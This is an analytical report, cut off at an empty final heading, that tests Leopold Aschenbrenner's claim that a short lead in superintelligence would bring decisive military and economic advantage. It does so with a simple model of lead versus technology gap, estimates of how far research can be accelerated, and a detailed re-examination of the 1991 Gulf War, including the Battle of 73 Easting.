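# Would a short lead in superintelligence give decisive military and economic advantage?

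## What the 2024 essay claims

Some AI researchers and investors expect that the first country to build machines far more capable than any human will gain an overwhelming military and economic advantage over every other country. The idea is older than today's AI systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays dated June 2024, that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and that the advantage would hold even against a rival with nuclear weapons.

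Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties when he wrote the essays. Born in Germany, he entered Columbia University at fifteen and later worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on a team that studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that by his account he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which OpenAI treated as a leak. He then published the essays, which total 165 pages, and founded an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, that bets on the growth of AI. As Axios (2024) pointed out in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, this gives him a stake in how people see the technology. The fund had invested with borrowed money and had to sell most of its public holdings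 when AI stocks fell in July 2026, as Buchwald (2026) reported in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*. The sale has hardly any bearing on how superintelligence would affect a war.

Aschenbrenner makes the claim in two chapters. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that AI could pass from human level to far beyond it in about a year, and sketches what it could do next. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he uses this to make a claim about military power and about the United States and China. He also gave a shorter spoken version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, connecting the steps in a few sentences.

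### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do the cognitive work of a skilled human in nearly every field. Few people agree on a definition, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes. *A Definition of AGI* requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Aschenbrenner defines AGI in terms of jobs, as a "drop-in remote worker" as intelligent as the smartest humans. The job that matters most to his argument is that of the AI researcher.

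Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Aschenbrenner compares the gap to the one between an adult and an elementary schooler. He also imagines billions of copies running at once, each thinking much faster than a person.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. The phrase comes from I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity would design still better machines.

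A lead is how many months or years earlier one side reaches a given AI capability than its rival. Its value depends on how fast capability is rising. When progress is slow, systems two months apart may be nearly identical. Aschenbrenner argues that during an intelligence explosion, a lead of months could mean that one side has a substantially superhuman system while its rival has a roughly human-level one.

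The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition, "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination", and also defines the term more narrowly as having an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require far more than the ability to threaten destruction.

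Aschenbrenner's usual phrase is "decisive military advantage", which is looser. The essay uses "decisive" both for an advantage that lets one side win a war with few losses and for one that no state anywhere can resist. The 1991 coalition's advantage over Iraq was decisive in the first sense but not the second, because the Soviet Union could have answered an attack with thousands of nuclear warheads.

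### Four claims of different strength

Aschenbrenner argues that a country can fall behind in one or two technologies such as stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Nuclear weapons are the only comparison he thinks might fit. He makes several claims about this dominance, some more confidently than others.

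| Lead | What the leader gains | His wording |
|---|---|---|
| One to three years | An edge like the coalition's over Iraq | "could mean" |
| A couple of years | "Complete dominance", with few casualties of its own | "would mean" |
| Mere months | A decisive advantage, perhaps before the AI is widely deployed | "plausible", if the intelligence explosion is rapid |
| None specified | Armed forces without superintelligence are "hopelessly outclassed" within years | "seems clear" |

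The claim about nuclear weapons belongs with the second row. He writes that it "seems likely" the advantage would be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it, and he describes three ways of doing so. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He adds that this leaves out future inventions, such as a way to deactivate the warheads from a distance.

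The leads in the first two rows overlap, since a couple of years falls within the range of one to three, but the claimed advantage grows from beating an army like Iraq's to disarming a nuclear power. In the conversation with Patel he links the two directly, saying that a couple of years could bring a Gulf War kind of advantage, including one that "even preempts nukes". Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition's victory cannot by itself support the larger claim, which has to rest on the sensors, drones and interceptors.

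To argue that a lead of months could be decisive, Aschenbrenner relies on what the first superintelligences might do almost at once. They might shut down a rival's forces by hacking. A modest swarm of drones could threaten every opposing leader with instant death, and the leading side could develop new bioweapons and withhold the cure. In a later chapter, *The Project*, he calls a lead of months "potentially decisive" without the condition that the intelligence explosion be rapid. He also predicts there that the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

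### The economic claim

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner calls it plausible that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, so that "within at most a decade" the leading countries' output would far exceed that of the others. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he raises this to 30% a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year".

An economy that grows by 30% a year doubles about every two years and eight months and is nearly fourteen times its original size after ten years, while one that grows by 2% a year is only about a fifth larger. Two doublings a year would multiply output about a millionfold in ten years, so the strongest version of the claim can only describe a short burst. The weaker version, 30% a year, is incomplete because Aschenbrenner does not give a growth rate for the countries that trail. If they reach superintelligence two years late,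 their own boom presumably starts two years late.

He cites the history of economic growth as precedent, using figures from the economist Robin Hanson. The world economy doubled every 860 years under farming, every 58 years in the age of science and commerce that began around 1730, and every 15 years under modern industry. He expects superintelligence to start another period of faster growth. He concedes that regulation, public resistance to robot factories and a preference for human nannies would hold down overall growth. He expects these obstacles to matter less in military production, where competition would push governments to remove them.

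### From AI research to weapons

The reasoning behind all these claims begins with progress in AI laboratories. Aschenbrenner thought AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027, mainly because the computing power behind the best systems and the efficiency of their algorithms had each been growing about threefold a year.

The 2024 essay argues that once AI can do the AI researcher's job, a laboratory can have as many researchers as its chips will run. It predicts fleets of tens of millions of chips. At 2024 prices, such a fleet would produce about a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) an hour. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, which is the essay's rough guess, or 6,000 an hour, the fleet would do the thinking of nearly 200 million people. Setting half the chips aside for experiments leaves the equivalent of about 100 million people, compared with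 the few hundred researchers at a leading laboratory in 2024.

He does not expect research to go a million times faster as a result, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and automated researchers would have no more chips for this than human ones. He settles on a tenfold speed-up, which he considers conservative, so that a decade of progress in algorithms takes a year or less. On the trend he assumes, a decade of progress makes algorithms about 100,000 times more efficient. That gain is comparable to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to going from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. He concludes that another step of that size, starting from AGI, would produce superintelligence.

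The acceleration then spreads. "It's an explosion that starts narrowly," he told Patel. He said the most profitable uses of the new systems are improving AI and solving robotics, which he regards as mostly a software problem. At first AI directs human factory workers through glasses and earphones, which makes anyone a skilled technician, and later robots take over. With robots to do the physical work, research in biology, materials and weapons can speed up too.

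Aschenbrenner expects a century of technological progress, including in military technology, in less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would amount to twenty or thirty years of progress, roughly the technological lead he credits to the coalition in the Gulf War.

The last step is production. An industrial explosion is rapid growth of physical output once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. It would let the leader make its new weapons in enormous numbers, and he writes of millions of interceptors and billions of drones. Hacking needs neither robots nor new factories, so it skips most of these steps, which is why it matters so much to the claim that a lead of months could be decisive.

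### What he concedes

*The Free World Must Prevail* has a one-sentence general caveat, in which Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or "the many frictions that could slow things down". He immediately adds that a decisive advantage does not require godlike advances.

He is more careful about the early steps in the chain. He says scarce chips are the most important bottleneck and accepts that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate. In his slower scenario, AI speeds up AI research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, threefold a year later, and tenfold in 2028 or 2029, with superintelligence by the end of the decade. He rules out an overnight intelligence explosion.

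The essay predicts "a few years of delay" for robots and calls a longer delay unlikely. That time would go to solving the software, testing in the physical world and building the first robots, before robots can build factories. The lead is also a few years, so a rival two years behind could have its own superintelligence before the leader's robot factories were running. The rival would still be two years behind, but the leader would no longer face a military from before superintelligence.

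In a footnote to the same chapter, Aschenbrenner expects a limited window before the leader has turned its AI into a "sufficient physical advantage", during which rivals will be tempted to attack its computing centres. By his own account, then, a lead in superintelligence would take time to become a military lead. He also thought in 2024 that the American lead might not last long enough to matter, because Chinese spies could steal the key algorithms or the AI system itself.

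### The questions inside the claim

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) counts this view as one of the three. Several other papers have begun to separate the assumptions the view depends on. Establishing whether one assumption holds does not settle whether the others do, and weaker versions of the claim need fewer of them.

1. How many years of military technology does one year of lead buy? Everything after this depends on whether ten is about right, and on whether weapons research can speed up as much as AI research.
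2. Does a technological gap of twenty or thirty years usually decide a war, or did the coalition win in 1991 for other reasons as well? Aschenbrenner also cites the Spanish conquests in the Americas, which raise the same question.
3. Would the leader's economy pull away before the trailing country's own boom began?
4. Could armed forces take up the new weapons within the time the lead allows? *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to superintelligence, points out that if AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.
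5. Could hacking do the job alone? *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this as an open problem, along with the stranger possibility that a leader might win by persuasion and propaganda, without physical force.
6. Is there a lead of the required length, and would it survive? According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a rival able to steal the leading system can always catch up, so long as it has the skill to run and improve what it has stolen. The same paper raises the possibility that progress is so continuous that no single step confers a decisive advantage.
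7. Could the leader stop a nuclear power from retaliating? *The Manhattan Trap* treats this as a condition that any decisive advantage has to meet. The Gulf War comparison can hold without it, at least against countries that have no nuclear weapons. "Complete dominance" cannot.
8. What would the trailing state do in the meantime? Aschenbrenner's footnote assumes that it would see the danger coming and might strike first.

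## How a lead in time becomes a lead in technology

A lead of one to three years can become a technology gap of twenty or thirty years only if military research speeds up a great deal. The simple model below illustrates how much, using guessed inputs. It was made for this report and is not a published result.

One year of ordinary progress here means what military research achieves in a calendar year today. Suppose two countries have equal military technology when a superintelligence takes over military research in one of them, the leader. The leader then makes *a* years of ordinary progress every calendar year, where *a* is the acceleration factor. The rival continues at the ordinary pace for *L* years, the length of the lead, and then speeds up by the same factor.

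During those *L* years the leader moves forward by *a* each year and the rival by one, so the gap widens by *a* − 1 a year. After that both move at the same pace and the gap stays where it is:

gap = (*a* − 1) × *L* years of ordinary progress

A century of military progress in a decade, which is what *Situational Awareness* predicts, means that *a* is about 10. Leads of one, two and three years then give gaps of 9, 18 and 27 years. Only the upper end of Aschenbrenner's range of leads reaches the 20 to 30 years he wants. (Multiplying the lead by ten gives slightly too much, because the rival makes ordinary progress while it waits.)

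| Lead | Gap if *a* = 3 | Gap if *a* = 10 | Gap if *a* = 30 | *a* needed for a gap of 20 to 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 year | 4.5 years | 14.5 years | 41 to 61 |
| 1 year | 2 years | 9 years | 29 years | 21 to 31 |
| 2 years | 4 years | 18 years | 58 years | 11 to 16 |
| 3 years | 6 years | 27 years | 87 years | about 8 to 11 |

If *a* is 3, even a three-year lead puts the leader only six years ahead in technology. For a six-month lead to be enough, weapons research would have to run at least forty times faster than today, so this arithmetic does little to support the claim that "mere months" could be decisive. That claim has to rest on hacking and the other early uses that Aschenbrenner lists.

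At the accelerated pace, a rival 18 years behind catches up to the leader's present weapons in 1.8 calendar years. The leader stays ahead only because it keeps advancing too.

### Getting the weapons into service

A new weapon design doesn't help in battle until factories have built the weapon and soldiers can use it. The fielding delay is the time from a working design to weapons in service in useful numbers. If this delay is the same for both countries, the gap between their weapons in service appears later but is no smaller.

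With *a* = 10, a two-year lead and a three-year delay, the two armed forces are level until the leader's accelerated designs start to enter service after three years. The gap reaches 9 years at the end of year four and the full 18 at the end of year five. By then the rival has had its own superintelligence for three years, and has had five years to notice what was happening and respond.

Unequal delays change the size of the gap as well as its date:

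gap = *a* × (*L* + rival's delay − leader's delay) − *L*

Each year of difference in fielding time changes the gap by *a* years of technology. With *a* = 10 and a two-year lead, the gap is 18 years if both sides field weapons equally fast. It falls to 8 years if the rival is one year faster and rises to 28 if the rival is one year slower. A rival that is two years faster comes out two years ahead, despite having reached superintelligence second. So at high values of *a*, a year saved in procurement and factory work matters about as much as a year's lead in AI. A leader whose superintelligence shortened its own fielding delay would gain from both, at least until the rival did the same.

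### A rival that copies or runs faster

In the model, both countries accelerate by the same factor, but there is no strong reason to expect that. If the factors differ, the gap grows or shrinks each year by the difference between them. If the leader's factor is 10 and the rival's is 8 because it is short of chips, an 18-year gap doubles in nine years. If the rival's factor is 12, the gap closes in nine years.

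In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner himself describes how the second case might arise. If China stole an automated AI researcher and took fewer precautions than the United States, it could get through its own intelligence explosion sooner and reach superintelligence first. *L* would then be negative.

Stealing the AI shortens the lead, whereas stealing weapon designs limits how large the technology gap can grow. If the rival obtains each design half a year after the leader finishes it, the rival is never more than half a year of the leader's progress behind. That is 5 years of ordinary progress if *a* is 10, compared with 18 without the theft. The rival still has to build the weapons, and stolen designs may be useless without the materials and skilled workers, so the limit holds only for a rival with industry of a similar standard.

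### If progress levels off

The model also assumes that both countries accelerate forever. A more general formula drops this assumption. At any moment, the gap equals the progress the leader made in the last *L* years, minus *L*. The gap therefore closes within *L* years once the leader's research returns to the ordinary pace.

Suppose military research runs at ten times the ordinary pace for five years, then returns to that pace once the easy discoveries run out. If the leader starts this boom two years before its rival, then by the end of year five it has made 50 years of progress at the ordinary pace and the rival has made 32. Two years later both have made 52. If the boom is shorter than the lead, the length of the boom limits the gap, so a one-year boom cannot open a gap of more than 9 years, however long the lead is.

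Aschenbrenner takes diminishing returns seriously, but he argues in *Situational Awareness* that even if the feedback loop fails to sustain itself, going from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of millions would still bring a very large one-time jump in AI algorithms. If the same held for weapons, the leader would benefit from the jump for *L* years before the rival made it too. That could be long enough to win a war, but only if the leader were prepared to fight one in that period.

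It is unclear whether research would level off soon. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that ideas generally get harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more effort. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies this finding to AI research and leaves open whether automation would outweigh the growing difficulty.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the returns to AI research. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their measure, *r*, is roughly the number of times software doubles in quality when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs, and slows when *r* is below 1.

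The central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI software run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the plausible range for two of them extends below 1. Using averages of the underlying figures, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and the researchers note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI runs into physical limits.

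In the model, a gradual climb of this kind delays the gap but does not change its final size, provided the pace stays at ten afterwards. The harder problem is that these figures are for software, and the *a* that matters for a war is the one for weapons.

### How fast could weapons research go?

Most published estimates of acceleration concern AI progress, the kind of research that is easiest to speed up. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports an estimate by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford institute Forethought. He thought the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years of progress in one was possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave an 18% chance that six years of AI progress would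 fit into two, also a threefold speed-up, in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on projects lasting a month.

The main case for a tenfold speedup across technology as a whole is Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). It allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work, and concludes that a century of progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort, which it later rounds up to 1,000-fold. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, it raises the requirement to 10,000-fold. In its conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, a thousand times more than required. The paper calls a century of progress in a decade "more likely than not".

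That extra factor of ten is an assumption, and its form matters more than its size. It implies that a country can make up for slow experiments with more thinking. But if some experiments take a fixed time, no amount of thinking will make up for the delay.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, build the fixed time into their formula:

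total research time = compressible time ÷ speed-up + fixed time

One example is a three-year biomedical project with 24 months of thinking and 12 of laboratory work, including 3 months of biological processes that nobody can speed up. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup. The biological processes take up 3 of those months, so even infinitely fast thinking and robots would make the project only twelve times faster. If AI speeds up only the thinking, the project takes about a year, a threefold speedup.

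For *a* to reach 10, the fixed part must be under a tenth of the time a project takes today. For example, a ten-year weapon programme that includes three years of tests that cannot be shortened can never go more than 3.3 times faster. At that speed, a two-year lead is worth less than five years of technology, compared with 18 years when *a* is 10.

A leader could run thousands of projects side by side, but how much this helps depends on how many steps must wait for earlier results. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that many steps must wait, because knowledge accumulates in sequence, and that a superintelligence would still have to wait for experiments and see most of its hypotheses fail. The argument comes from the philosophy of science and does not quantify the limit. Better scientists also waste fewer experiments.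 Aschenbrenner reports in *Situational Awareness* that colleagues at AI laboratories thought most projects could use a third to a tenth of the computing power if researchers avoided bugs and ran only the most informative tests.

The evidence on how much physical work can be sped up is thin. Hebenstreit and colleagues took their speed-ups from 20 figures in 16 publications, many of them for small tasks under ideal conditions. In one protein-engineering project, researchers estimated that a system running continuously could finish in one or two weeks. The real project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with six to twelve months by ordinary methods. When Hebenstreit and colleagues showed their most optimistic speed-ups to eight senior biomedical researchers, seven thought the figure for carrying out experiments was too high. Eight people from one field are limited evidence,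 and testing a rocket motor doesn't involve waiting for cells to grow. But a full test still takes as long as the motor burns, and parts meant to last for years need durability testing.

Aschenbrenner allows a few years of delay for robots, including time for physical testing, which he concedes is "fundamentally slower" than simulation. In a footnote he calls robots that do research at ten times human speed the "slow version", because superintelligences would do as much as possible in simulation. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Simulation is a better answer to slow testing than fast robots, which shorten the preparation for a test more than the test itself. It is likely to work best for weapons that resemble existing ones, because its results can be checked against decades of test data. Much less data exists for the entirely new kinds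 of weapon that Aschenbrenner expects.

Forethought replies instead that overall progress follows the average field, not the slowest. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges in a footnote that such averages are not straightforward, since a field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy. The average is also the wrong measure for a war. An interceptor needs a sensor, guidance software, a motor and a warhead, and a century of progress in guidance software does not make up for a motor that is still being tested.

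Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because it takes time to run experiments, create supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation. They also think a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, "such as in cyberspace". Both can be true if *a* differs from weapon to weapon. Cyberweapons can be tested on a computer in minutes, so their *a* could come close to that of AI research. For submarines, missiles and interceptors, *a* could be closer to 3 than to 10.

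## The 1991 Gulf War as the main analogy

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. A coalition led by the United States spent nearly six months building up its forces in the Gulf, began bombing on 17 January 1991 and sent in its ground troops on 24 February. Four days later it had freed Kuwait and stopped. Aschenbrenner uses this war to illustrate what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, the gap he expects a short lead in superintelligence to open, is worth in battle. (He also cites the interception of nearly all the missiles in Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, but only in passing.)

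He gives the coalition's losses as 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraq's as 20,000 to 50,000 dead and over 3,000 tanks, in a 100-hour ground war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. By his account, the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, although an attacker would normally want three to five times the defender's manpower. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better fighters and reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. He says these advances were not godlike but were "utterly and completely decisive".

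### Checking the figures

The figure of 292 deaths probably doesn't cover the whole coalition. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996), an article on why the coalition lost so few people, counts 240 coalition dead, 148 of them American. American Heritage gives 147 Americans killed in action, and adding the roughly 145 who died in accidents and from other non-combat causes makes 292. If the number comes from this sum, it leaves out the other countries' dead and includes people Iraq did not kill. The figure of 31 coalition tanks lost also looks high. According to Biddle, Iraqi forces destroyed 15 coalition tanks and perhaps 25 other armoured vehicles. Some of the other 16 tanks may have been hit by coalition fire.

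Nobody counted the Iraqi dead. Just after the war the US Defense Intelligence Agency guessed about 100,000, and later analysts argued for a few thousand, so Aschenbrenner's range falls in the middle of a much wider range of estimates. The figure for Iraqi tanks is better supported. Bombing destroyed about 48% of the tanks Iraq had in and around Kuwait and left about 2,000, which implies that it destroyed about 1,850. The US Army's VII Corps, the main attacking force, claimed as many as 1,350 more. Many of the destroyed tanks were empty, and the US Marine Corps estimated that this was true of most armoured vehicles destroyed on its part of the front.

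Aschenbrenner's comparison of troop numbers is wrong, or at least out of date. During the war, the American command thought it faced 547,000 Iraqi soldiers. Later estimates go as low as 183,000, and the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the US Air Force, estimated 200,000 to 220,000 on the eve of the ground attack. The coalition had 795,000, so by the Survey's figures it outnumbered the Iraqis by between three and a half and four to one, which is within the range Aschenbrenner says an attacker normally needs.

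The result is just as extraordinary after these corrections. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Biddle calculates that this was under a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 and under a twentieth of Germany's in its conquests of Poland and France. Experts had tried hard to forecast the losses, but every published forecast was too high, the best by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten.

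### What the bombing achieved

Most early explanations credited technology, and air power above all. The Survey's figures only partly support this. By the time the ground war began, Iraq had lost nearly half its tanks in the theatre, about 30% of its armoured troop carriers and just under 60% of its artillery. But the Republican Guard, the elite divisions stationed well behind the border, had lost less than 24% of its tanks. The Survey's summary concluded that the Iraqi army "did not run out of tanks, armored personnel carriers, or artillery".

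In *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, Press (2001) concludes from the four days of ground fighting that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory. He credits the much better training and equipment of American and British ground troops, along with Iraq's bad timing in invading Kuwait. *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), a defence blog post, summarises his claim that bombing did not cripple the Iraqi army's movement, communications, supplies, morale or numbers, but calls his evidence inconclusive. It is also hard to see how losing half its tanks could have been unimportant to the army. Press's argument is stronger for the Republican Guard, which kept most of its tanks and still lost almost every battle it fought.

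The new weapons also performed less well than the Pentagon and manufacturers claimed. For its report *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, matched the Survey's database of air strikes with wartime damage assessments and interviewed more than 100 pilots. The Pentagon had reported that 80% of the bombs dropped by the F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets. GAO estimated that 41% to 60% of planned F-117 strikes hit, partly because no bomb was released in a quarter of them. The maker of the most advanced laser-guided bomb advertised "one target, one bomb", but in GAO's sample at least two were dropped on every target, and the average was four. Unguided bombs made up 92% of everything dropped, and GAO found no consistent link between an aircraft's cost and its performance.

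Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* attacked an earlier summary of the same study for giving the impression that stealth aircraft and guided bombs were no better than older, cheaper systems. The magazine is not neutral about the Air Force, but the data are too poor to support GAO's comparison. Damage assessments existed for only 357 of 862 strategic targets, and different aircraft often bombed the same target, so nobody could tell which of them had destroyed it. A real advantage could easily have gone undetected. GAO itself found that guided bombs needed fewer hits on small targets than unguided ones, and that the F-117 was highly effective even at its lower hit rate.

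GAO's figures show that the coalition used a few new systems and many old ones, including B-52 bombers and the tankers and jamming aircraft that supported everything else. Its forces were therefore not uniformly 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's.

### The Battle of 73 Easting

On the afternoon of 26 February, in a sandstorm, three troops (company-sized units) of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. Captain H. R. McMaster attacked at once with nine M1 tanks and twelve Bradleys, which are lightly armoured fighting vehicles. In about 40 minutes his troop hit 37 Iraqi T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. By the end of the battle the three troops had destroyed 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire killed one American and destroyed one Bradley, and the Americans lost a second vehicle to friendly fire.

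Iraqi conscripts at the border surrendered in large numbers, but the Republican Guard fired back at 73 Easting and counterattacked after dark. The political scientist John Mueller summed up one view of the war as "The Americans gave a war and no one showed up," which fits the conscripts but not the Guard. Biddle estimates that at least 600 Iraqi tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles resisted across the theatre. If they had fought as effectively as the Arab armies of 1967, they would have destroyed about 160 coalition vehicles rather than about 40.

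Superior numbers don't explain these battles either, because the coalition often didn't outnumber the Iraqis locally. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade frontally attacked an Iraqi brigade of about the same size in prepared positions and destroyed it without losing anyone.

Biddle thinks better tanks alone don't explain the outcome. The Marines mostly drove M60A1s, a 1960s tank without thermal sights or the newest armour, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In mock battles at the Army's training centre in California, a very well-trained home team using simulated T-72s almost always beat American units with the newest equipment.

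Biddle argues that the difference came from bad Iraqi mistakes combined with a coalition that had the technology and skill to exploit them. The Republican Guard piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand gave away their positions from thousands of metres away and barely slowed a modern tank shell. The Guard's forward posts gave no warning of the attack. After weeks of bombing, crews had learned to leave their vehicles and take shelter whenever something exploded, so many Iraqi tanks were empty when the American tanks opened fire.

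### Fighting the battle again by computer

After the war, researchers reconstructed the Battle of 73 Easting in detail from battlefield surveys and interviews with participants. Biddle, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, used an Army combat simulation to rerun the battle with some of the facts changed. The only Iraqi mistakes he varied were the badly prepared positions and the lack of warning.

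| US advantages | Iraqi mistakes | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights, control of the air and a well-ordered advance, as in the real battle | Poor positions and no warning, as in the real battle | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning only | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Both | 16 |
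| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights, no control of the air | Both | 40 |
| Straggling advance | Both | More than 25 |

Against Iraqis who made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles despite having all their real advantages. A properly dug-in tank stays below ground until its crew sees a target. Thermal sights worked at long range through the sandstorm, but the Americans had nothing to see until the two sides were close, so they lost the benefit of their longer range.

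Apart from the two mistakes, the simulation gave the Iraqis American-quality gunnery, maintenance and coordination. The case with no mistakes therefore describes soldiers as good as the Americans using Iraqi equipment, not the real Republican Guard with the two mistakes corrected. The result also depends on how deeply the Iraqi tanks are dug in. The US Army's own version gave them shallower positions that left the turrets exposed, and American losses were much closer to those in the cases with one mistake remaining. Biddle's argument that a skilled defender can limit the effect of superior technology therefore depends heavily on the defender having good cover.

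In 1997 Press disputed Biddle's view that the coalition needed both skill and technology, arguing that either would have been enough. He cited Burqan as evidence that skill was enough, because poorly equipped Marines beat off an Iraqi counterattack there without loss. He cited Wadi al-Batin as evidence that technology was enough, because the M1A1 tank's armour stopped Iraqi shells there even at very short range.

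Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replies that the Marines at Burqan were defending, which is much easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 T-72s, firing from standing positions at close range, scored between four and eleven hits. Because their shooting was terrible, the battle is weak evidence of how the M1A1 would do against a good army. Even these crews destroyed four M1A1s, mostly by hitting the thinner armour at the side or rear.

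I think Biddle's argument is stronger, but he and Press were partly answering different questions. Press wanted to explain why the victory was so one-sided, while Biddle wanted to explain why coalition losses were ten times lower than in earlier one-sided victories. Both questions matter here because Aschenbrenner uses the war to show that the leader would win and would do so "without taking significant casualties". On Biddle's account, whether casualties stay low depends a good deal on the enemy.

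### How a superintelligence lead compares

In his reply to Press, Biddle suspects that the result would have been much the same if the Iraqis had been given American equipment and used it as badly as they used their own. If so, the coalition won because its weapons were deadly enough to punish mistakes and the Iraqis made so many of them, not because of the technological gap. That would weaken the analogy with a lead in superintelligence.

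It isn't clear that the gap was 20 to 30 years, either, and Aschenbrenner does not explain how he measured it. The T-72 entered service in the early 1970s and the M1A1 in the mid-1980s, about a dozen years apart, and the Marines' M60A1 was older than both. A smaller gap would in one way help his case, because if a dozen years was enough, then with weapons research running ten times faster than today, a lead of about 16 months would open that gap. But the coalition also had many advantages besides newer technology.

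According to GAO, the coalition had nearly six months to deploy, train and prepare, in terrain and weather that mostly suited air attack. Iraq made little use of electronic countermeasures and flew almost no fighters. It also had no way to close the technological gap, whereas a country two years behind in superintelligence would soon be designing weapons as good as the leader's.

The coalition's soldiers also knew their equipment well. At 73 Easting, 85% of American shots hit, at ranges of up to 2,000 metres, which took years of practice. In Biddle's simulation, a badly organised advance raised American losses more than tenfold, even with the best equipment and an incompetent enemy. An army that received a generation of new weapons in two or three years would have little time to learn to use them, unless the weapons largely operated themselves.

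The coalition's aim, to free Kuwait, was also limited. RealClearHistory's *Gulf War 'Success' Bred American Hubris* (2022), an opinion piece, praises the quick liberation but describes the war's end as haphazard. More than a month of bombing had not persuaded Iraq to leave, and many Republican Guard tanks escaped across the Euphrates before the ceasefire. Saddam Hussein stayed in power. "Complete dominance" would mean forcing a government to accept far worse terms than giving up a country it had occupied for half a year.

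Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the war suggests that the coalition would have struggled to find any with the sensors of the time. By the end of the air campaign, planners had identified less than 15% of Iraq's nuclear-related facilities. Although the coalition controlled the sky, its concerted hunt for mobile Scud launchers produced no confirmed kills. Aschenbrenner expects far better sensors to solve this problem, and they might.

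All these advantages were present at once, so the outcome of the war cannot show how much each one contributed. Biddle partly addresses this problem by comparing battles within the war and simulating one of them. The war showed that an attacker can destroy a large army with almost no losses of its own, which few people believed in 1990, but one war is not enough to estimate how often a gap of this size would produce that result.

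### If the gap were much wider

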